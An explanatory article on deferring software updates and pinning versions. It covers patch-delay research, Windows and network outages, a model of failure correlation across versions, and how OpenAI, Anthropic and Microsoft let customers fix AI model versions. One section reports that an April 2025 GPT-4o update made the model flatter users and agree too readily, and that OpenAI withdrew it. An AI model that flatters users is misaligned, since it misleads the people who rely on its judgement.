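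The evidence for the 10-day and 30-day result is weak. Beattie and colleagues acknowledged that, with only 20 faulty patches, the bends could be due to chance. A ten-day wait would have avoided at most half of the faulty patches, since the median was 17.5 days. A patch that a vendor revised didn't necessarily break anyone's machine. One patch was harmless for four months until it clashed with a later Windows release, but the study counted it as faulty from the start.

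The study's model has held up better than its two numbers, and it explains why one company can sensibly use several delays at once. If attackers are already using a flaw, *p_breach* is high from the first day, and an exposed server should get the patch almost immediately. If an update contains no security fix, the company can wait a month or more. Many content updates exist to catch new attacks, which is a good reason to delay them by hours rather than weeks.

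Replacement patches can be faulty too. Vendors released replacements for 19 of the 20 faulty patches, usually on the day they announced the problem, and three of those replacements, about one in six, were also faulty. An administrator who has just paused a bad update is therefore safer sending the corrected one through the test group first than installing it everywhere at once, even if each group waits only a few hours.

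The model assumes that other people's experience with an update will be available, and Beattie and colleagues noted that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it.

### Windows Server 2025 in November 2024

All these calculations assume that machines don't update before the chosen delay ends. In November 2024, some companies found that servers running older editions of Windows had automatically upgraded to Windows Server 2025, which Microsoft had released on the first of the month.

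Parmar's *Windows Server auto installed* (2024) reports that Heimdal, whose software manages updates for its customers, learned of the problem at 12:16 UTC on 5 November and had traced it by 18:05. Heimdal blamed Microsoft for labelling the upgrade KB5044284, the number of a Windows 11 update, and then blocked that number on its customers' servers. Neowin's *Microsoft blamed for Windows 11 KB5044284 automatically upgrading Server 2022 to 2025* (2024) reports that, by Heimdal's count, about 7% of its customers had already received the upgrade.

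Microsoft had marked the upgrade as optional and blamed third-party update software, saying that some of it had treated the upgrade as recommended. Microsoft did not consider the shared number a mistake, and ITPro's *Microsoft admits users received unexpected upgrades to Windows Server 2025* quotes the company as explaining that the two products used the same numbering and would continue to do so.

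Both accounts may be partly right. A tool that identified updates by number could have mistaken the upgrade for a routine update even though Microsoft had marked it as optional. The affected companies were relying on another vendor's software to hold the upgrade back, and that software depended on Microsoft's labels. This was therefore not a clear case of Microsoft overriding a Windows deferral. According to Microsoft's guide, feature deferrals don't apply to Windows Server because servers don't get feature updates through Windows Update, yet Microsoft offered Windows Server 2025 through Windows Update as an optional upgrade.

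The upgrade was hard to undo, so companies had to restore servers from backups, rebuild them or buy licences for an edition they hadn't asked for. Update groups could still have limited the damage. If a company's tool sent routine updates to a few test servers first, it would have sent them the unwanted upgrade first too. Heimdal blocked the upgrade within hours of the first report, which could have been before it reached the company's other servers.

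### Windows 11 in April 2025

Microsoft's own controls failed five months later. From 12 April 2025, some Windows 10 machines were offered Windows 11 even though their administrators had used Intune to block it. ITPro's *Intune flaw pushed Windows 11 upgrades on blocked devices* reports that Microsoft blamed a "latent code issue". Some of the machines installed the upgrade, and administrators had to return them to Windows 10 manually. ITdaily described the scale of the problem as unclear.

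Like the fault in the Falcon sensor, this one did no harm until something else changed, but it was in the system that was supposed to block an unwanted release. According to Petri's *Unexpected Windows 11 Upgrade Prompts Triggered by Microsoft Intune Glitch*, a recent change to Microsoft's service had exposed it.

Microsoft enforces the deferrals that administrators set in Intune. According to Microsoft, Intune stores only the customer's policy and passes the details to another Microsoft service, Windows Autopatch, which determines which updates are approved. Thousands of companies may choose different delays but depend on the same few services to enforce them. A fault in those services could send an update to many of their machines at once.

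While it worked on a repair, Microsoft advised administrators to pause all feature updates, which it thought might prevent further upgrades. It helps to know in advance which other settings can stop an update if the first setting fails, and to try them on a test machine.

A company can also detect this kind of failure itself by checking each day whether every machine is running the version its group should have. If a machine with a 90-day deferral is running a version of Windows released last week, the deferral has failed, and the administrator can pause updates before the rest of the group installs that version. The version data should come from the machines themselves, because the settings page may still show a 90-day deferral after the update service has stopped applying it.

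## Calculating how far staggered versions decorrelate failures

A company that runs several versions of a product has some protection even if nobody stops a faulty release in time, because a fault in only one version leaves machines on the others working. A simple model gives a sense of how much protection to expect. Its probabilities are invented, but it shows which facts about a fleet matter most.

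### Version concentration

*Version concentration*, or H, is the chance that two installations picked at random run the same version. To calculate it, square each version's share of the fleet and add up the results. If 60% of machines run the newest version, 30% run N-1 and 10% run N-2:

*H = 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46*

A fleet on a single version has an H of 1, and a fleet split equally between four versions has an H of 0.25.

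Suppose that in any month each version has a probability *p* of failing because of a fault of its own, whatever happens to the other versions, and that the fault stops every machine on that version. Two random machines run the same version with probability H, and then both fail with probability *p*. They run different versions with probability 1 − H, and then both fail only if both versions are faulty, which has probability *p*². Altogether:

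*chance that both fail = Hp + (1 − H)p²*

Correlation measures how strongly two machines tend to fail together. It is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always fail in the same months. To get it, subtract the chance that both would fail if they were independent, *p*², and divide by *p*(1 − *p*):

*correlation = (Hp + (1 − H)p² − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = H*

Without shared faults, the correlation between the failures of two randomly chosen machines is H, however reliable the versions are. *Decorrelation* here means a fall in this correlation.

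### Adding shared faults

Now suppose that a shared fault also strikes the whole fleet with probability *c* each month. A random machine then fails with probability:

*f = c + (1 − c)p*

Two random machines both fail with probability:

*both = c + (1 − c)(Hp + (1 − H)p²)*

and the correlation between them is:

*correlation = (both − f²) / (f(1 − f))*

With *p* = 1% and *c* = 0.5%, each machine in the fleet split 60/30/10 fails in 1.495% of months, and two random machines both fail in 0.963% of months. The correlation is therefore about 0.64, compared with 0.46 without shared faults.

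The formula simplifies to:

*correlation = 1 − (1 − H) × p/f*

As shared faults make up more of the failures, the ratio *p/f* falls and a spread of versions does less to decorrelate failures. The table gives the correlation for several fleets, with *p* fixed at 1%.

| Fleet | No shared faults (H) | c = 0.5% | c = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90%, 8% and 2% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
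| 60%, 30% and 10% | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Four equal versions | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Ten equal versions | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Any number of versions | Close to 0 | At least 0.33 | At least 0.50 |

The first few versions bring most of the benefit. With *c* at 0.5%, going from one version to four equal ones halves the correlation, and adding six more lowers it by only another 0.10.

A content channel that the version setting doesn't cover adds to *c*, because a bad file can reach every version at once. Suppose a company splits its machines equally among four versions, and the probability of a shared code fault is 0.5%. If bad content adds another 0.5%, *c* is about 1% and the correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Spreading the machines over ten versions would only lower it to 0.55. Keeping four versions and staggering the content too would bring it back to 0.50 or lower, so this company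 should deal with the content channel before adding versions.

### Smaller outages, but more of them

In this model each machine fails in about 1.5% of months however the company divides its fleet, but the pattern of outages changes a great deal. With *p* = 1% and *c* = 0.5%:

| | One version | 60%, 30% and 10% | Four equal versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of machines that fail | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
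| Chance of some outage in a month | 1.5% | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Chance that at least half the machines fail | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.56% |
| Chance that all the machines fail | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The company with four equal versions has an outage about three times as often as the company with one, but it loses all its machines at once only a third as often. Whether that is better depends on how much worse a total failure is than a partial one. An airline that can run on three-quarters of its computers but can't run without any would probably accept the extra small outages. A company whose technicians can repair 1,000 machines as easily as 250 has less reason to accept them.

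In the table, the 60/30/10 fleet loses at least half its machines as often as the single-version fleet does, because 60% of them share a version. An administrator who mainly fears losing more than half the fleet should look at the largest share as well as H.

### What the model leaves out

**Time.** The model treats the shares as fixed, but update groups change them constantly. Take the five groups from the earlier Windows example, which receive a monthly quality update on days 0, 2, 4, 7 and 10:

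| Days after release | Machines on the new version | H |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1% | 0.98 |
| 2–3 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 4–6 | 30% | 0.58 |
| 7–9 | 80% | 0.68 |
| 10–27 | 100% | 1.00 |

H averages about 0.91 over 28 days. For 18 of those days, every machine in the company runs the same version, and a latent fault triggered on day 15 would reach them all. If the company instead puts 60% of its machines on N, 30% on N-1 and 10% on N-2, H stays at about 0.46 all month.

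The model also gives every version the same chance of failing. In practice a new release is more likely to have an obvious fault that nobody has found yet, while an old one is more likely to lack a security fix.

H weights all machines equally, but some matter more. Suppose the 10% on N-2 are servers that carry 80% of the company's work, and the other two groups carry 10% each. Squaring the shares of work gives 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.64 = 0.66, well above the 0.46 for machines. The company is less diverse than its machine shares suggest, and it could fix this by moving some of the servers to another version.

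A machine can fail because another one did. If half the servers crash, the other half may collapse under the extra work, even though their version has no fault. An attacker who breaks into one computer can also use it to reach others. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) simulated attacks on whole networks in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* and found that a mixture of programs didn't always make a network safer. The result depended largely on how secure each program was, since a badly written one could give attackers a way in. They also found that assuming that flaws were independent exaggerated how much harder diversity makes an attack.

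### How much one release shares with the next

In the model, *c* is an assumption. For real software, the best evidence on how much successive releases share comes from old security flaws. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, traced 140 flaws through seven and a half years and 15 releases of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first. They found when each flaw entered the code and when someone reported or repaired it.

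Of the 140 OpenBSD flaws, 87 (62%) were already present in the first release studied. Half of those took at least 2.6 years to be reported. OpenBSD publishes a new release about every six months, so a typical flaw from that first release was present in five or more releases before anyone reported it.

Their counts also show what an N-2 setting would have achieved. From the third release in the study onward, people found 124 flaws in whichever release was then the newest:

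| Where the flaw existed | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Only in the newest release | 8 |
| In the newest release and the one before it | 7 |
| In the newest release and both of the two before it | 109 |

In a fleet divided between N, N-1 and N-2, 88% of these flaws would have been present on every machine. If shared faults made up 88% of failures in the model, the 60/30/10 fleet would have a correlation of about 0.93, so staggering versions would do almost nothing to decorrelate failures.

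This is because most of the code stays the same. In the last release of the study, 96% of the lines were unchanged from the previous release, and 61% were unchanged from the first release, more than seven years earlier. Ozment and Schechter consider these figures underestimates, because their method counted a line as new after even a trivial change.

Some of their choices make flaws look older or more widely shared than they were. If they were unsure when a flaw first appeared, they used the earliest possible date. They also left out flaws that existed only in old releases, though a machine on N-2 can have a flaw that the developers have since removed. The 88% therefore measures only how often a flaw in the newest release is also in the two before it.

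A larger study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* by Shi, Zou and colleagues, reached similar conclusions about OpenBSD. It followed 263 flaws in OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 in Firefox from 2011 to 2020. Flaws in Firefox had shorter lives on average, but Firefox went from release 4 to release 75 in those nine years, with a new release about every six or seven weeks. A flaw that lasted a year would pass through about eight releases in Firefox, compared with two in OpenBSD.

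These studies probably overstate *c* for the faults that most worry administrators on update day. A security flaw can remain in software for years because it causes no harm until somebody finds it. A fault that crashes computers as soon as they install an update is usually new, since users would have noticed it in the previous version. An N-1 setting should therefore separate machines well for new faults but poorly for latent ones, such as the fault in Falcon sensor 7.11.

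### Why separately written programs also fail together

If successive releases share most of their code, a company might get more protection from programs with no code in common. Engineers proposed this in the 1970s for safety-critical systems and called it *N-version programming* (N is the number of programs and is unrelated to N-1 settings). Several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the programs run together, and the system uses the majority answer. The benefit depends on the teams making different mistakes.

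Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked alone and weren't allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted, and 27 did. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

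Six of the programs never failed, and all but four gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those cases eight programs failed together.

Some students made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They used the angle at one of the points, but forgot that the points are in line when the angle is 180 degrees as well as when it is 0. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 cases and another on 37, and the first failed on all 37 of those cases. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults involved students from both universities.

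Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained mathematically why this should happen. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all possible programs for a task that fail on input *x*. A random program fails on a random input with a probability equal to the average of θ. If two programs are chosen independently, both fail on the same input with a probability equal to the average of θ². The difference between the second figure and what independence would give is the variance of θ:

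*chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ*

The variance is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a program to fail. If some inputs are harder than others, programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even when their authors had no contact with each other.

Suppose one input in 100 is hard enough to make half of all programs fail, and the other 99 cause no failures. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. Instead, they both fail on 1% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%, which is 100 times as often.

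Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from versions of one small program, each between 327 and 1,004 lines long, and that most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. However, the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also wrote a version with several faults that appeared in other people's. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might still be useful, but that engineers shouldn't calculate its reliability as if the versions failed independently.

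Separately written programs still do far better than successive releases at avoiding shared failures. In the experiment, when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same case about 1.8% of the time, many times the average failure rate of 0.07%. In OpenBSD, a flaw in the newest release was also in both earlier ones 88% of the time. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because one is for wrong answers on tests and the other is for flaws in code, but the gap is very wide.

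*The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes a study by Garcia and colleagues, who searched the US National Vulnerability Database for security flaws shared between operating systems. They concluded that using different operating systems helps to build a system that can withstand a break-in. Other research in the survey found that competing database and web server products have very few failures in common.

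A company that must avoid a total failure may get more protection from running a few essential machines on a competitor's product than from keeping any number of machines on N-2. It would then have to buy, learn and maintain a second product. Writing a second program used to be too expensive for most organisations, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that AI models write code cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, they may share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

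### Ericsson's expired certificate, December 2018

On 6 December 2018, mobile networks in several countries failed at the same time because of a fault in Ericsson equipment that tracks phones and manages their connections to the 4G network. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) attributed the fault to an expired certificate in "two specific software versions". A certificate is a digital file that software uses to prove its identity to other software.

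Mobile World Live's *Ericsson takes blame for widespread outages* names O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan among the operators affected. According to SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018), all its Ericsson packet switches, in both Tokyo and Osaka, stopped working properly at 1:39 pm. The two centres were supposed to back each other up. About 30 million lines lost 4G service for almost four and a half hours. Phones then fell back on the older 3G network, which didn't have the fault but became overloaded. The model leaves out this kind of spread from one network to another.

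Ericsson told SoftBank that the software had been in service for nine months and had failed simultaneously at operators in 11 other countries. Deferring the update by days or weeks would not have helped, because the calendar date triggered the fault. An operator that installed the software in March and one that installed it in November would both have lost service on 6 December.

Running a different version on some switches could have helped. By Ericsson's account, the failures were limited to customers on the two versions, and SoftBank restored service by putting an older version on all its switches. If it had kept the switches in Osaka on that older version, they would presumably have kept working, although they might not have been able to carry the whole country's traffic.

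An N-1 setting might not have been enough, since two versions contained the expired certificate. Ericsson didn't say whether they were consecutive. If they were, an operator with half its switches on each would have had an H of 0.5 and still lost all of them. For this trigger, the loss depended on the combined share of switches on the two versions.

Testing could have removed the fault from both. In an emergency review after the outage, Japan's communications ministry asked operators whether they checked the expiry dates of certificates and tested software with the clock set to a future date. It also asked whether they avoided the newest version or waited until other operators had used it for a while. SoftBank's reply, *ソフトウェアに起因する通信事故の発生を踏まえた緊急点検について* (2019), describes trying new software on as few machines as possible, then extending it in stages to every machine. Once the rollout is complete,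 however, all the switches are on the same version again, and only something like the future-date test would reveal a certificate that expires months later.

### Cloudflare's two proxies, November and December 2025

Cloudflare runs a service that sits between websites and their visitors. Its *proxy*, the program that handles each request, filters out attacks and passes the rest on to the website. In late 2025, Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older proxy, FL1, to a replacement written in a different programming language, FL2, when two outages less than three weeks apart tested both proxies.

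On 18 November, a database change caused Cloudflare to produce a faulty version of the file its proxies use to recognise bots, programs that visit websites automatically. The file contained duplicate entries and was twice its normal size. Cloudflare sent it to servers across its network, as it did every few minutes with each new version. FL2 had a fixed limit on the number of entries and crashed when the file exceeded it.

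On 5 December, while working to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in a popular web programming tool, Cloudflare's engineers switched off an internal testing feature. They used a system that changes settings across the whole network within seconds, and the change triggered a bug that had been in FL1's code for years.

| | 18 November | 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Older proxy (FL1) | No error pages, but the proxy scored every visitor as a bot. Websites that blocked visitors by score turned away real people, and other websites worked normally | Websites that used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules returned errors, and other websites worked normally |
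| Newer proxy (FL2) | Visitors saw error pages | Websites worked normally |

Cloudflare sent both triggers to its whole network without a gradual rollout, so the outages were limited by the difference between the two programs, FL1 and FL2, and not by the channel. The December outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers with roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. More customers would have lost service that day if all of them had still been on FL1, and none would have if all of them had already moved to FL2.

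The old program did better in November and the new one did better in December, so a customer could not have avoided both outages by always choosing the older or the newer version. The two outages also resemble the model's pattern, in which a mixed fleet fails more often but loses less each time. However, FL2 was a rewrite of the old program, whereas an ordinary N-1 release would have contained most of the code that failed.

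The model also can't represent what happened to FL1 in November. It counts a machine as either working or failed, but FL1 kept running and gave wrong answers. A website owner who watched only for error pages would have seen nothing unusual while the site turned customers away. To know whether a second version survived a trigger, an administrator has to check that it is behaving correctly as well as running.

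## Pinning an AI model to a fixed version

OpenAI's model name gpt-5 is an alias, which OpenAI can point to a newer snapshot, and only the dated name gpt-5-2025-08-07 is a pin. Requests for either name may get the model that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's changelog doesn't record any move of gpt-5 to a newer snapshot, and later models have their own names, such as gpt-5.1, but OpenAI has moved several of its other aliases.

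### How OpenAI moves an alias

On 15 December 2025, OpenAI released a new snapshot of gpt-realtime-mini, a model for live voice conversations. The model's undated name, or alias, still pointed to the October snapshot for 29 days. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI switched it to the December snapshot and also updated the aliases of three other audio models.

Suppose a company ran a telephone helpline on this model. If its code used the alias, every call would have switched to the new model in January, but if it named the October snapshot, calls would have stayed on that snapshot because OpenAI kept it available. The company could also have sent a tenth of its calls to the December snapshot as soon as it came out and compared the results before moving the rest.

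The alias therefore worked like a 29-day deferral, but OpenAI chose the length, and its December changelog entry didn't give a date for the move. Every application on the alias also moved on the same date.

An alias can go unchanged for so long that a developer could easily mistake it for a pinned version. The alias gpt-4o-mini-tts, for example, pointed to the speech model's March 2025 snapshot for almost ten months before OpenAI moved it in January 2026.

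Other aliases move often. OpenAI's chat-latest follows the model in ChatGPT, and the company logged new snapshots for it on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. The rule for choosing the model also changed, from the newest "Instant" model in June to the newest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers by August. OpenAI recommends other models for applications that customers depend on.

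An application may call several models, and each needs its own pin. For example, a developer might pin the model that writes the answers but screen them for harmful content with omni-moderation-latest, which has no date in its name. Searching the code for every model name is a quick way to find unpinned ones.

### Anthropic's undated names

Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5-5 is a fixed snapshot, although it looks like an alias because its name has no date. The same is true of claude-sonnet-4-6 and the other Claude models released since then. Anthropic calls the belief that these names point to the latest version "a common misconception".

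The misconception is understandable because Anthropic's older short names, called aliases, do move to newer snapshots. Anthropic used to tell customers that it typically moved an alias within a week of releasing a new snapshot, and it recommended dated names for production applications. A developer whose application still requests the alias claude-sonnet-4-5 can pin the model by changing the name to claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929.

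Customers can also get Claude models through other companies' clouds, where the names differ slightly. On Google Cloud, older names have an @ before the date, as in claude-haiku-4-5@20251001, and newer names are the same as Anthropic's own. Amazon Bedrock puts "anthropic." in front of the name.

### Microsoft's upgrade options

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. A customer there creates a *deployment*, which has a name and a model version, and its application sends requests to the deployment. The version can therefore change without any change to the application's code. For ordinary deployments, Microsoft offers these settings:

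- **Upgrade once new default version becomes available.** Microsoft moves the deployment to each new default version.
- **Once the current version expires.** The deployment keeps its version until Microsoft retires it, then moves to a newer one.
- **Opt out of automatic model version upgrades.** The deployment keeps its version and stops working when Microsoft retires it.

Microsoft announces a new default version at least two weeks in advance. According to Microsoft's *Working with models*, the company then upgrades deployments on the automatic setting within two weeks of the change.

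Choosing a version doesn't by itself turn off upgrades. If nobody has chosen an upgrade setting, Microsoft upgrades the deployment when its version expires. An administrator who wants the deployment to stop working instead of changing models has to opt out of upgrades.

When a pinned version expires, the upgrade can be large. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of gpt-4o and upgraded standard deployments of them to gpt-5.1, a model from a later generation. Microsoft hadn't offered gpt-5.1 as a standard regional deployment anywhere before then, so customers who wanted to test it first had to use another type of deployment. Microsoft's general policy is to make a replacement available in its "global standard" deployment type about 90 days before the old model retires.

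The settings don't cover every case. Microsoft never automatically upgrades provisioned deployments, for which customers reserve computing capacity. When it retires a preview model, it either moves customers to a replacement, usually with at least 30 days' notice, or withdraws the model, so they can't stay on it.

A company can use these settings to create update groups. For example, it might let a test deployment upgrade automatically and opt out for the deployment its customers use. Microsoft recommends on its community blog that every AI application in production have a named owner. That person could check the test deployment after each upgrade.

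### Agent programs

With an agent program, the customer has to pin both the program and the model it calls. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing and editing software, offers controls for each.

By default, Claude Code updates itself to every new release. *How to Check and Update Your Claude Code Version*, a third-party guide, describes a "stable" channel that runs about a week behind and claims that releases with major faults never reach it. That can only be true of faults that people find before the release gets there. Companies that want to wait longer can require an approved range of versions, a feature announced in Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026).

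Like Chrome, Claude Code downloads feature flags, which can switch parts of the program on or off. Anthropic has added a setting that stops these downloads and leaves each flag at its built-in default.

The slower channel doesn't pin the model. Claude Code accepts short names such as "opus" and "sonnet", which are aliases for whichever version Anthropic currently recommends. The version can also depend on the provider. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, "opus" at one point meant Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's own API, Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's platform on AWS, and Opus 4.6 on Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Foundry. Three companies with identical settings could therefore have been running three different models without planning to.

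Naming a full version in the main model setting only sets the model each session starts with. A user can still choose "Default" from the menu, which selects the newest recommended model. To prevent this, Anthropic tells administrators to combine three settings: the starting model, the list of models users may choose, and the version that "Default" and the short names refer to.

Anthropic's example of this has two gaps. First, it pins users to claude-sonnet-4-5, which is one of the older aliases on Anthropic's API. The full dated name would be safer, though it makes little difference in practice because Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists only one dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Second, the example lets users choose "haiku" without fixing its version. Claude Code also uses the Haiku setting for some background tasks, so those tasks could change models even for users who never choose Haiku.

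### Consumer apps and downloaded weights

ChatGPT users can choose between models, but they can't keep a model from changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes an update on 16 March 2026 that changed the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant but not its name. Five days earlier, OpenAI had removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT, and conversations that had used them continued on newer models.

Customers have the most control over a model whose weights they can download. In August 2025, OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. If a company runs a copy on its own computers, OpenAI can't change or remove it, but the company has to install any improvements itself. If the company pays a hosting provider to run the model, the provider chooses the copy of the weights and the software that runs it.

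| What the customer uses | What is fixed | Who can change the version | How the customer learns of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alias, such as gpt-5 | Only the name | OpenAI | OpenAI's changelog |
| OpenAI snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 | The model snapshot | The customer, until retirement | The customer makes the change |
| Anthropic identifier, such as claude-sonnet-5-5 | The weights and configuration | The customer, until retirement | The customer makes the change. Anthropic sends an email before retirement |
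| Azure deployment, automatic upgrades | Only the deployment's name | Microsoft | At least two weeks' notice of a new default |
| Azure deployment, upgrade on expiry | The version, until retirement | The customer, then Microsoft at retirement | Email and service alerts before retirement |
| Azure deployment, no upgrades | The version, until the deployment stops | The customer | Email and service alerts before retirement |
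| Claude Code, stable channel | Nothing permanently, but updates come about a week late | Anthropic | The program's version number |
| Claude Code, "opus" or "sonnet" | Only the short name | Anthropic, unless the customer sets a version | The program's status screen |
| ChatGPT | Nothing | OpenAI | Release notes |
| Downloaded weights on the customer's computers | The weights | The customer | The customer makes the change |

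"Fixed" in this table refers to the model or program version, not to the serving stack around a model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and described the new version as more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The update also made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. On 29 April, OpenAI announced that it had withdrawn the update for this reason.

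Developers could reach GPT-4o through several API names, and they weren't all equally exposed:

| Name | Did it get the update? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Yes | OpenAI announced both the update and its withdrawal |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | Probably | OpenAI had defined this alias as the latest GPT-4o model in ChatGPT |
| gpt-4o | Probably not | OpenAI logged no new GPT-4o snapshot that month for the alias to move to |
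| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 and earlier snapshots | No | They were fixed months before the update |

The answer for chatgpt-4o-latest is uncertain because OpenAI didn't mention the API when it announced the April update. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that another GPT-4o update was available through this alias. The answer for gpt-4o depends on the changelog being complete, but OpenAI doesn't log every snapshot when it comes out. For example, the December 2025 snapshot of sora-2 first appears in the log on the day the alias moved to it.

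A pin would plausibly have helped a developer using chatgpt-4o-latest. Suppose a company used that alias to review business plans. For up to four days, its customers might have received praise for weak plans. The company's error alerts would not have gone off, because the model was still answering normally. Pinning to gpt-4o-2024-11-20 would have avoided the change, but the company would also have missed the improvements OpenAI made to chatgpt-4o-latest in March.

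The case is weaker evidence for choosing a dated snapshot over an ordinary alias. Applications on the undated gpt-4o were probably as safe as those on gpt-4o-2024-11-20, because OpenAI apparently hadn't sent the update to either. Both were protected because they ran an older model than ChatGPT, whose users tried the new one first. The withdrawal shows only that OpenAI preferred the previous version to the April one, and the older snapshots may also have flattered users.

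OpenAI withdrew another update in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it. The company had intended the update to improve the length of o4-mini's answers, but its monitoring tools flagged more responses for their content. A customer who received each update a week late would have avoided both problems.

A week isn't always enough. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spends thinking on some ChatGPT settings and accidentally shortened it on the "Extended" setting too. OpenAI restored the old level on 4 February, 25 days later.

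## Checking what can still change behind a pinned AI model

A snapshot keeps at most a model's weights constant, so an administrator needs to list everything else that shapes an answer, including the serving stack, the model's tools and the data it reads.

### What lies outside the snapshot

Whoever runs a model chooses its numerical precision, which is how many digits the computer uses for each number. Using fewer digits saves memory and money but slightly changes the results. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and choosing one. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change the choice, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

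The inference code, which carries out these calculations, changes too. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and said in its changelog that the weights had not changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine other companies that hosted Meta's Llama models and found that only two disclosed optimisations that alter a model's outputs.

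Hardware is another source of variation. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon, Nvidia and Google chips, and each type needs its own optimised code. Anthropic aims for the same quality on all of them, but a fault in the code for one type affects only the requests that run on those chips.

If a request contains an image, a separate encoder turns it into numbers that the model can process. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in this step that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. It advised customers who send images to repeat their tests. This is sensible even when the change is an improvement, because a developer may have written instructions to work around the bug.

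In a plain API request, the customer writes the instructions, but in a chat app or an agent program, the vendor adds its own and can change them, along with the rest of the program. For example, OpenAI's Agents API runs the agent program for the customer. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI began shortening the history of long sessions in the background by default, and warned that this could increase token use. Customers could restore the old behaviour with a setting, but only if they knew about the change. The cut in GPT-5.2's thinking time in ChatGPT was also a change to the program around the model.

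| What can change | Who changes it | Does the customer hear about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and inference code | The company that runs the model | Sometimes, in a changelog |
| Hardware | The company that runs the model | Rarely |
| Image processing | The company that runs the model | OpenAI logged its 2026 fixes |
| Routing to another model | The model provider or the cloud company | Through a notice, a field in the response, or not at all |
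| Safety filters | Usually the model provider | Sometimes in an announcement, or when a filter blocks a request |
| Hidden instructions and session handling | The vendor of the app or agent program | Sometimes, in release notes |
| Tools | The provider for built-in tools, the customer for its own | Sometimes, in a changelog |
| Retrieved data | Website owners, or the customer's own staff | Usually not |

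### Anthropic's three faults in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse, although customers were still requesting the same models by the same names. Anthropic began investigating late that month and found three faults in its serving stack, which it explains in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages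 tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips. It occasionally caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or to make obvious syntax errors in code.

The third was a fault in the compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for Google's chips. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its system sometimes dropped the most probable next token, so it added a workaround. In August 2025, it rewrote the code that chooses tokens and removed the workaround, believing the rewrite had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and this bug began to affect answers.

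| Fault | Models affected | Dates on Anthropic's own API | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August. Anthropic began deploying the fix on 4 September and finished by the 16th | 0.8% at the start, 16% at the peak |
| Stray characters | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for Opus, 25 August to 2 September for Sonnet | Not published |
| Dropped tokens | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku, and to 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

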